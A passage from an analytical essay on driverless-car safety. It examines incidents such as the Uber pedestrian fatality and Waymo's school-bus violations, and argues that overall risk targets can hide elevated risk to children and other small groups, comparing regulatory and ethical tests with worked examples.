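| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
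| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It also assigned each object a likely destination based on its class. None of the classifications recorded for her was "pedestrian", and the software expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the next lane to continue along that lane.

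The car was 74 metres from the woman 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 72 km/h. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, 1.2 seconds were left, and Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. The safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone, was looking down until about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

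A test that counted detections would have recorded this pedestrian as found more than five seconds before her death. The error belongs in the last term of the formula, and a detector's miss rate doesn't capture it. Such errors could also be more common for some groups than for others. The software didn't settle on a class for a person walking with a large metal object, and it might have the same difficulty with a person in a wheelchair or behind a pram. One crash of a test vehicle can't establish such a difference between groups, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The NTSB also criticised the company's supervision of its safety drivers, so the software was only part of the cause.

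### Driverless taxis and children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to the report, Cruise had raised the concern in a safety assessment that its cars might not take extra care around children. After running simulations, the company could not rule out that one of its cars would have hit a child. Cruise disputed that its cars were failing to detect children. The concern could be valid even if Cruise was right about detection, because a car can detect a child and still treat her like an adult, who is less likely to dash into the road.

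The public record doesn't settle how large the risk was. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already opened an investigation on 16 October 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the investigation covered 950 vehicles and examined whether they exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway. It did not single out children, and the agency closed it in January 2025, a month after General Motors had stopped funding the taxi service. The Cruise case is therefore weak evidence about how many children such cars would have injured, but it is evidence that a company can identify a risk to one group internally while the public sees only figures for all groups combined.

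At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries.

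Waymo presented the crash as a success. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's claims that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human driver's car would have carried more than five times as much energy into the collision. But the model assumes a driver "in this same situation", so it doesn't consider whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

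The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. A slightly lower speed could have prevented it. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph over some distance would have stopped completely over the same distance from just under 16 mph. This rough calculation assumes the same braking and ignores how the girl's own movement would have changed the timing, but it shows how much a small difference in speed can matter when a child appears suddenly.

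NHTSA is also examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the hour, the other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A miss rate can't show whether it did, because the car detected the girl and braked.

### Passing stopped school buses

The risk from Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses falls almost entirely on children. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, noting that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judging that similar incidents had probably already happened.

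In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an August software release. Its cars are programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and the release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. When a car had properly stopped for a bus, the software sometimes treated it as being in the bus's way and made it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. It also said that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses.

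That defence has some force, since passing a bus need not injure anyone if the car reliably detects every child. But stopping for the bus protects children even when the car fails to detect them. If the car doesn't stop, more children encounter a moving car, and any weakness in detecting them matters more.

The incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The car's software had correctly identified this as a possibility, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The report also describes another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

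It is still unclear whether the recall fixed the problem. NHTSA began to examine this on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that some were more complex than the reports implied and that Waymo was not always entirely at fault.

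Nobody has reported a child injured in these incidents, so they do not show that Waymo's cars injure more children around school buses than human drivers do. Human drivers break this law too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

### Crash counts by type of road user

Crash data reflect the combined effect of every factor in the chain. Waymo has by far the most driverless mileage in the United States, with 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to a human baseline for the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes that injured someone with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

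| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's injury crashes of all types were 82% less frequent than those of human drivers, and its crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. In an earlier analysis, at 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The reductions have persisted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

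The result for pedestrians is strong. Seven crashes is a small number and may partly reflect luck, but even 14 would be 85% below the human baseline. Waymo raised that baseline to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the baseline would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

Independent researchers have found a smaller benefit using a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but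 they include data up to June 2026 and leave out crashes without injuries, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Waymo's published charts split the results by city, severity and type of crash, but not by age, race or disability. The company attributes the limited detail to the data on human drivers, which contain little about individual crashes. Seven crashes would also be too few to divide into groups with any confidence. KQED reported that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Nobody can estimate the risk to children from those two events without knowing how often children were near the cars and how many contacts human drivers would have had in the same places.

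Another weakness of the baseline is that it accounts for where Waymo's cars drive but not for the time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages. If the taxis do a larger share of their driving late in the evening than ordinary cars do, they meet fewer children, and part of any reduction in child injuries would come from when they drive. Late-night streets are also more dangerous in general, so the same omission could make the taxis look worse overall.

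Even with these limits, the crash counts show that the miss rate in detector tests is not the chance that a car will never find a pedestrian. If pedestrians as a whole faced anything like a 24% chance of that, Waymo could not have had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles. There could still be a large difference between children and adults within that low total.

### Human drivers also impose unequal risks

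The comparison with human driving is incomplete if it assumes that human drivers treat everyone the same. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins tested this in Portland, Oregon, in *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (2015). They had Black and white men, dressed alike, step up to the same crossing in the same way, and recorded which drivers stopped. On average, twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

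The experiment was small and measured waiting, the start of the chain, rather than injury. Still, longer waits and less predictable drivers give people more reason to cross in a risky gap. An automated car that stops for anyone at a crossing could remove this difference if it detects everyone equally well. But driving software trained on recordings of human drivers might reproduce the difference, which is a reason to test yielding as well as detection.

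*Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated that wheelchair users' death rate as pedestrians was 36% higher than that of the general population. This is a rate per person per year. If wheelchair users spend less time on the streets than other people, as seems likely where pavements are poor, their risk per hour there is more than 36% higher. A fleet that cut every pedestrian's risk by 90% would save many wheelchair users' lives but leave the relative gap unchanged.

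## Can an overall risk limit hide a dangerous risk to one group?

An overall risk limit can hide a dangerous risk to one group because it caps only the average, which can stay low even when that group's risk is very high. The smaller the group, the higher its risk can be without pushing the average over the limit.

### What a limit on the average guarantees

Overall risk is the sum of every group's risk, weighted by exposure:

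overall risk = (p₁ × r₁) + (p₂ × r₂) + …

Here p is a group's share of all the hours that people spend near the cars, and r is the group risk per hour. No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If the overall risk stays within a limit T, then p × r is at most T for each group, and therefore:

r ≤ T ÷ p

Meeting an overall risk limit guarantees only that a group's risk is no higher than the limit divided by the group's share of total exposure. If the limit is one serious injury per million hours, a group with half of the exposure could face up to two injuries per million hours of its own exposure, and a group with 1% could face up to 100.

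A group's risk could reach those maximums only if everyone else faced no risk, which won't happen. The table also gives the highest possible group risk, as a multiple of the limit, in two less extreme cases.

| Group's share of exposure | Everyone else at zero risk | Everyone else at half the limit | Everyone else at 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
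| 1% | 100 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500.5 | 100.9 |

The last column is the most worrying. A fleet that puts nearly everyone at 90% of the permitted risk would look unremarkable, yet a group with a thousandth of the exposure could face 100 times the limit before the overall risk exceeded it. Nobody has measured a gap in injuries anywhere near that size, but a company can't rule one out by showing only that it meets the overall limit.

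A group's share of exposure can also be much smaller than its share of the population. If wheelchair users were 1% of a city's residents but spent a tenth as long on its streets as other people, they would have about 0.1% of the exposure, and the guarantee would be ten times weaker for them than if they had 1%. A regulator could in principle compensate by tightening the overall limit, but would have to set it at T ÷ 100 to be sure that a group with 1% of the exposure stayed below T. Checking the group's own risk would usually be easier.

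### A design that is safer overall and worse for children

Suppose human drivers in one city injure 90 adults and 10 children a year. A company proposes to replace them with driverless cars of design A, which would injure 40 adults and 12 children a year. Adults and children would spend as much time near traffic as before, so each group's risk would change by the same percentage as its injuries.

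| | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Design A | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Change | −56% | +20% | −48% |

The figures are invented, but a car could plausibly produce them. Design A removes the risks of drunk driving and phone use, which protects many adults. But it detects children late and, unlike a careful human driver, doesn't slow down beside parked cars.

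Design A would meet a fixed limit of 60 injuries a year, and its total would easily pass a comparison with that of human drivers. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable might help the children if the company found a cheap remedy. But if the company counts only injuries prevented per pound spent, it may find that protecting the 40 adults is better value. Whether a regulator should accept this trade-off is a moral question, separate from whether the totals show it.

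A large enough fall in total injuries gives each group some protection. If the total falls by a fraction f, a group can end up worse off only if it had less than 1 − f of the original injuries, because at worst it suffers all the injuries that remain. Design A leaves 52 injuries, so judging by the total alone, injuries to children could have risen from 10 to as many as 52. If a fleet is 10% safer than human drivers, any group with less than 90% of the original injuries could be worse off. If it is five times as safe, only groups with less than 20% could be, and if it is a hundred times as safe, only groups with less than 1%.

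The same reasoning gives a partial answer about Waymo, whose cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have been expected to have 93. Ignoring chance, a group of pedestrians could be worse off with Waymo only if it accounted for fewer than 7 of those 93 crashes, or about 7.5%. That is reassuring for any large group. We can conclude little about wheelchair users, who probably account for a smaller share, and Waymo's published baseline doesn't show whether children's share is above or below 7.5%.

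### How "safer than human drivers" became the usual target

The criterion of positive risk balance comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel that wrote 20 rules for the federal transport minister. Under rule 2, the authorities may license automated systems only if these promise to cause less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, if the balance is positive, risks that the technology can't avoid are no reason to keep it off the road.

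The idea spread quickly. The German cabinet adopted a plan to put the Commission's results into practice, as Traffic Technology Today reported, and BMW engineers cited the licensing condition at the start of their safety assessment (Fahrenkrog, Wang and colleagues, in *Prospective Safety Effectiveness Assessment of Automated Driving Functions*). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists positive risk balance among four grounds that the engineering standard ISO 21448 offers for accepting a residual risk. Part of the appeal must be practical, since governments already collect crash statistics on human drivers and the comparison is easy to understand.

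Regulators have mostly taken human driving as their baseline too. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined a UN and an EU regulation and found it unclear how manufacturers could use them to address anything beyond net accident statistics. Britain may give manufacturers more choice. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the transport department commissioned, advised against one numerical threshold for all vehicles and proposed letting manufacturers choose and justify a principle, whether positive risk balance or another.

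The Commission considered more than totals. Rule 2 opens by putting the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", and rule 5 calls for cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. For crashes a car can't avoid, the Commission thought that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to vaccination, where everyone's risk falls and nobody knows beforehand who will suffer the rare side effect. The Commission did not make equal risk reduction a condition for licensing. Design A would fail such a condition because it raises the children's risk. The industry's usual target keeps the Commission's balance but drops most of the protections that accompanied it.

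### The case that a positive balance is not enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue against relying on total risk alone in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that automated cars must be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but say a car can meet this condition and still be unacceptable.

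Koopman and Widen's most direct objection is risk transfer, in which one group's risk rises while the risk to others, or to everyone together, falls. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagined an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought this might still not be acceptable, despite the net gain of 900 lives. Koopman and Widen name children, disabled people, road workers and people with darker skin among the groups to watch. Much of their argument predicts that the public would reject such outcomes, but they don't offer a survey of how people judge transfers between groups. Even if that prediction is wrong, the total is still an inadequate measure, because a count of 52 injuries doesn't show who suffered them.

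They also object to harm that follows a pattern. In one of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a more extreme case in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He calls such clusters "risk hot spots" and stresses that he doesn't expect this one to occur.

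In these examples, more children are killed and their deaths share a cause, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a fleet in the city above injured only 5 children a year instead of 10, all of them beside school buses. Children as a group would be safer, although those who take the bus might not be. The pattern would still matter to an engineer, since one repair can often prevent injuries that share a cause. Waymo's cars have shown such a pattern by repeatedly failing to stop for school buses, and investigators could act on it before anyone had reported an injured child.

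### Which human driver, in which car?

A positive balance also depends on the choice of baseline, and possible baselines vary widely. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that the rate varies by a factor of 3.4 between American states, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. A developer who tests a new car in good weather on quiet streets and compares it with the national average therefore gains a large advantage that has nothing to do with the software.

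Policy choices also affect the baseline. Some people would leave out drunk drivers because they think a new technology should have to be safer than a sober human. Suppose drunk drivers injured 30 of the 90 adults and one of the 10 children in the city, and sober drivers on the same trips would have injured none of them. The baseline is then 60 adults and 9 children. Although the cars are the same, Design A's improvement in the total shrinks from 48% to 25%, and the rise in children's injuries grows from 20% to 33%.

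Getting the baseline right matters more for groups than for totals, because the right baseline can differ from one group to another. Waymo's baseline leaves out the time of day, which matters especially for children because few of them are out at night.

Koopman and Widen call the last of these problems a risk subsidy. An automated car usually comes with other new equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, which also works when a person is driving. In their hypothetical case, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the existing fleet, but only because of the braking system, and the car is more dangerous when the computer drives than when a human does. They also cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment. Those cars still compared well with the average American car,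 which had less safety equipment.

Applied to design A, the subsidy could hide a good deal. Suppose that human drivers in the same new cars, with the same emergency braking, would injure 30 adults and 6 children:

| | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, existing cars | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human drivers, new cars | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Design A | 40 | 12 | 52 |

The computer driver injures 44% more people than a human would in the same car, and twice as many children. The right comparison depends on the decision. If the choice is between driverless cars and the old fleet, the first row shows how the risk to people on the street would change. If the company could sell the same cars with steering wheels, the second row shows how much safety those people would give up with the driverless version. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving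 Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which would remove much of the newer car's safety advantage from the comparison.

Koopman proposes that a car meet several conditions together, rather than be judged by a single number. Even a weighted total, such as one that counts a pedestrian's death double, would let gains for one group offset losses for another. One of his conditions is a positive risk balance, and others cover negligent driving, traffic law and risk transfer. His wording on risk transfer is not quite consistent. In the 2024 slides he says to avoid increasing any group's risk, while in the essay he forbids a "substantive" increase. Two extra injured children a year might or might not count as substantive.

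### What speaks for an overall target

Defenders of overall targets have three good arguments. The first is that a total counts every life equally. Under design A, 50 fewer adults are injured each year. A rule that protects children from any increase would give two injuries more weight than those 50, and its supporters need to justify this. Some defenders think the total alone is enough to justify deployment. Koopman and Widen trace the popularity of this view to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, in which a 10% improvement on human drivers was enough to favour early deployment.

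A change in total injuries can also be detected sooner than a change in injuries to one group. After one year of design A, 52 injuries against an expected 100 would leave no serious doubt that the cars were safer overall. But 12 injuries to children against an expected 10 would be almost no evidence that the cars were more dangerous to children, since human drivers who injured 10 children a year on average would injure 12 or more in about three years out of ten by chance. A regulator who waited for a firm answer on children might wait many years, and more adults would be injured in the meantime.

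This advantage has limits. Deaths are so rare that even their total takes a long time to measure. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at roughly one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Waymo has since passed 271 million miles, but at the American rate, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over that distance. Past totals can also mislead about future risk, because one faulty update reaches every car in a fleet within days. Waymo's August 2025 software release, for example, made some cars drive past stopped school buses.

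The third argument is that a total does not depend on how anyone defines the groups. Design A raises injuries to children from 10 to 12, but injuries might fall from 4 to 3 among children under eight and rise from 6 to 9 among older children. A company could point to the younger children and a critic to the older ones, or the company could report only on "pedestrians" and show no group worse off. With enough small groups, some will appear worse off by chance alone. Suppose human drivers injured an average of one person per year in each of 20 small groups, and a fleet halves everybody's risk. In any given year, there is about an 85% chance that injuries in at least one group will appear to have at least doubled.

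That is a strong argument against searching the data afterwards for a group that did badly. It is a weaker argument against checking a short list of groups that were chosen beforehand for a good reason, and the detector tests give such a reason for children. The total is also less neutral than it sounds, because somebody had to decide whether it covers all road users or only those outside the car, and which human drivers to use as the comparison. The three arguments justify keeping an overall target, but they don't show that a fleet that meets it is safe for children.

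### Older industries limit the risk to the most exposed person

Nuclear plants, chemical works and railways had this problem long before driverless cars did, and their regulators did not rely on average risk alone. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, combines a duty to weigh costs against benefits with a ceiling on the risk to any individual. It explains that weighing costs against benefits alone sets no upper bound on the risk that one person may have to bear. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still ties its decisions to the guide.

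| Yearly risk of death to an individual | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000, for workers | Unacceptable except for fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000, for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A separate limit covers what safety engineers call societal risk, the danger of many deaths at once. HSE considers the risk at a major industrial site intolerable if there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Such a limit would rarely matter for driverless cars, because they tend to injure people one at a time.

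HSE's example of a misleading average is domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people in Great Britain each year, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped heating safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk than everyone else. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. By the T ÷ p bound, if all the deaths had fallen on one person in 151, each person in that group would have faced a risk exactly at HSE's limit for the public.

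To apply the limits, HSE assesses the risk to "hypothetical persons" rather than to each real person. For a nuclear site, one might be a child who is always in the nearest house, and another a person who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as anyone plausibly could. These hypothetical people mostly represent extremes of exposure. A child and an adult who use the same crossing for the same hour a day could easily become one hypothetical person, and the assessor would miss that the car detects the child later. HSE's guide does call for extra assessments where a group is particularly vulnerable, so an assessor who already suspected a problem with children could add a hypothetical child at the crossing.

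The ceiling is also too high to rule out design A. Suppose 20,000 children live in the city and one in 40 of the injuries is fatal. With 12 injuries a year, a child's average yearly risk of death is about 1 in 67,000, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the risk has risen by a fifth. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite", and that hazards with a low average risk can still fall unfairly on the young or the old.

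Radiation protection uses a similar approach. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), defines the representative person as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people in a group, excluding those with extreme habits. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and regulators hold each source to a fraction of that because a person may live near several, according to the Korean translator's preface to ICRP's *Assessing dose of the representative person for the purpose of radiation protection*. Slides from ICRP (2004), made while the definition was still in draft, show a task group considering the 95th percentile of doses as a guide for choosing this person.

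So the representative person is someone who receives a high dose, who may not be the person most harmed by a given dose. ICRP (2021) describes effective dose, its measure of whole-body exposure, as only an approximate indicator of risk, because lifetime cancer risk also varies with age at exposure, sex and population group. For a driverless car, the closest thing to a dose is the number of encounters. If a child and an adult had the same number of encounters, a limit on encounters would protect them equally only if the car detected them equally well.

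Minimum endogenous mortality, a railway safety criterion that ISO 21448 also lists, takes the death rate of the age group with the lowest mortality and allows a new technology to add only a small amount to it. In rich countries that group is school-age children. This makes the limit strict for everybody, but the children's death rate is used only to set the limit. If an engineer compares the limit with the average risk from a fleet, the fleet could meet it while a group with 10% of the exposure faces up to ten times the limit.

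Railway regulators also divide people into categories and judge each one separately. When the EU set its second round of rail safety targets, trespassers made up 60% of deaths and level crossing users 29%, so a target for passengers alone would have missed most of the deaths. In Britain, the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Indicators* cover passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers, others, and society as a whole. These categories are based on what a person is doing on the railway, so a wheelchair user who needs longer to cross the tracks is in the same category as everyone else at the crossing.

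Researchers in Darmstadt have applied this approach to cars. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* proposes requirements for society, for users of automated vehicles and for other road users, whom it divides further by how they take part in traffic. This would separate Design A's effect on pedestrians from its effect on passengers, but the pedestrian figure would still combine injured children and adults.

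## When is an unequal risk unacceptable?

People who agree on every figure in a safety case can still disagree about whether an unequal risk is acceptable, because they apply different moral tests. Five tests cover most of the debate:

- Least total harm: choose the option that injures the fewest people.
- No group worse off: every group must be at least as safe as it is with human drivers.
- A fixed ceiling: no group's risk may exceed a set level.
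- Equal or near-equal risk: no group may face much more risk than another.
- Priority to those at greatest risk: bring down the highest group risk first.

The city from the previous section shows where they differ. Design A has a positive risk balance but injures more children than human drivers do. Suppose the company could also build design B, which would injure 60 adults and 8 children, or design C, which would injure 70 adults and 4 children. People in the city spend 100 million hours a year near traffic, and children account for 5% of those hours.

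| | Human drivers | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults injured | 90 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Children injured | 10 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Total injured | 100 | 52 | 68 | 74 |
| Adults' risk (injuries per million hours) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Children's risk (injuries per million hours) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Children's risk ÷ adults' risk | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Two of the tests rank the options, and three give a pass or a fail. The ceiling and the permitted ratio below are invented, like the injury figures.

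| Test | Human drivers | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| No group worse off than under human drivers | Baseline | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ceiling of 1.5 injuries per million hours for every group | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Near-equal risk: no group above 1.25 times another | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Priority to the group at greatest risk | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |

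Design C does well on four tests partly because three of them, the ceiling, near-equality and priority, penalise a high risk to the worst-placed group. Adding up the tests a design passes would therefore count much the same consideration three times. Design C injures 8 fewer children a year than design A but 30 more adults, and anyone who chooses it has to justify that trade-off.

### Least total harm and the cost of waiting

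The argument for minimising total harm is that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it. Its best-known defenders in this field, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports their finding that the early start could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Starting early saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a clear case of the perfect being the enemy of the good.

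Their point applies with some force to the children in the example. Suppose engineers could repair design A so that it injured only 4 children a year, but the repair took two years. If the city waited, human drivers would injure 180 adults and 20 children over those two years. If it used design A immediately, the cars would injure 80 adults and 24 children. Waiting would therefore mean 4 fewer injured children and 100 more injured adults.

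This argument depends on delay, however. If designs A, B and C are all ready today, choosing among them involves no waiting, so the case for A has to rest on the total alone. Kalra and Groves counted all deaths together, so their results can't show who would be worse off under an early start.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues against relying on totals. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so the total favours sending him. Hansson says a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to one individual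 and infringe his rights, though he doesn't say that sending him would be wrong.

Hansson's underlying complaint is that adding up harms and benefits across people treats them as containers, so that a large enough gain to some can justify any loss to others. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) points out that mainstream economists usually reject this reasoning. They decline to say that a poor person's gain outweighs a rich person's loss, yet risk analysts routinely let one person's benefit outweigh another's danger.

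Someone who favours minimising total harm can reply that the repairman's case is persuasive because his chance of death is 90%. A child in the city faces a risk of a few injuries per million hours, and intuitions about near-certain death may not apply to risks that small. Hansson accepts that there is a case for minimising expected damage when regulating car safety equipment, because there are so many crashes that the expected total is a good forecast of the actual one. But that forecast doesn't settle which people it is fair to injure.

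### What each person can ask for

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. The right is prima facie, meaning good enough reasons can override it, and he works towards a rule for when they do.

Requiring only that the total benefits outweigh the risk would again ignore who bears the risk and who benefits. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, no one could drive, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip across town. Hansson therefore allows exchanges. People accept the danger from each other's cars because each of them is also allowed to drive, and a family living near one factory may use the products of another. Such a system could benefit everyone and still give one class all the dangerous jobs and hardly any of the advantages, so his final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only within "an equitable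 social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

In his 2000 talk, he presents the same idea as a change in what the risk-imposer has to justify. The risk-imposer must give reasons for accepting that a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, is exposed to the risk, not just reasons for accepting the risk in general. If Ms Smith is a seven-year-old in the city with design A, the fall from 100 injuries to 52 doesn't justify her exposure, because her own risk has gone up.

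Contractualists, of whom T. M. Scanlon is the best known, also look at people one at a time. They hold that a rule is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it, and in the strict form of the view they compare individual complaints and never add them together. In the example, replacing human drivers with design A raises a child's risk by 0.4 injuries per million hours and lowers an adult's by 0.53. Judged by size alone, an adult's complaint against keeping human drivers is slightly stronger than a child's complaint against design A. But choosing A over C raises the child's risk by 1.6 and lowers the adult's by only 0.32, so the child's complaint is five times as strong, however many adults there are. Whether children can reasonably reject design A therefore depends on what else the company could build.

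Hansson doubts that contract theories can settle such questions. If they require actual consent, anyone can veto anyone else's use of a car. If they ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, the answer depends on how those people treat risk, and they wouldn't all follow the same rule. Someone who didn't know whether she would be an adult or a child would pick design A if she went by the average risk, but design C if she wanted to avoid the worst position.

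### No group worse off than under human drivers

A regulator can simplify much of this by requiring that automated driving not raise any group's risk. An expert group appointed by the European Commission made that demand in the first of its 20 recommendations. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, say that the vehicles must at least not increase physical harm overall, compared with a properly calculated benchmark for conventional driving. They add that, as a matter of justice, no category of road user should face more risk than under that benchmark. Cleaner air or less congestion can't compensate for extra injuries. Santoni de Sio (2021), a member of the group, notes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that its 14 members spoke for themselves and not for the Commission.

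Recommendation 1 applies to each new model and each update, so a company can't use its fleet's good record to offset a bad release. The Waymo release behind the school-bus incidents would have needed its own check.

The recommendation's example categories are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. With only those categories, design A could pass, because the pedestrian figure would hide its effect on children. The report elsewhere lists children among the most vulnerable road users, so applying the test to them fits its purpose.

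Many people will find this test attractive because its requirement is modest. A company that can't keep children as safe as they are now seems unfit to operate on their streets. But the test would also reject a very large gain because of a very small loss, as design A shows. One could soften it by allowing small increases, as Koopman does in his essay, but then somebody has to decide how much the total must improve to justify a given amount of harm.

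It also treats present-day driving as a fair starting point. Human drivers in the city already put children at 2.1 times the risk of adults, and a design that preserved this ratio would pass. The result also depends on which drivers are used as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to careful and competent drivers, and if they were the benchmark, design B might no longer leave children better off.

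### A ceiling on every group's risk
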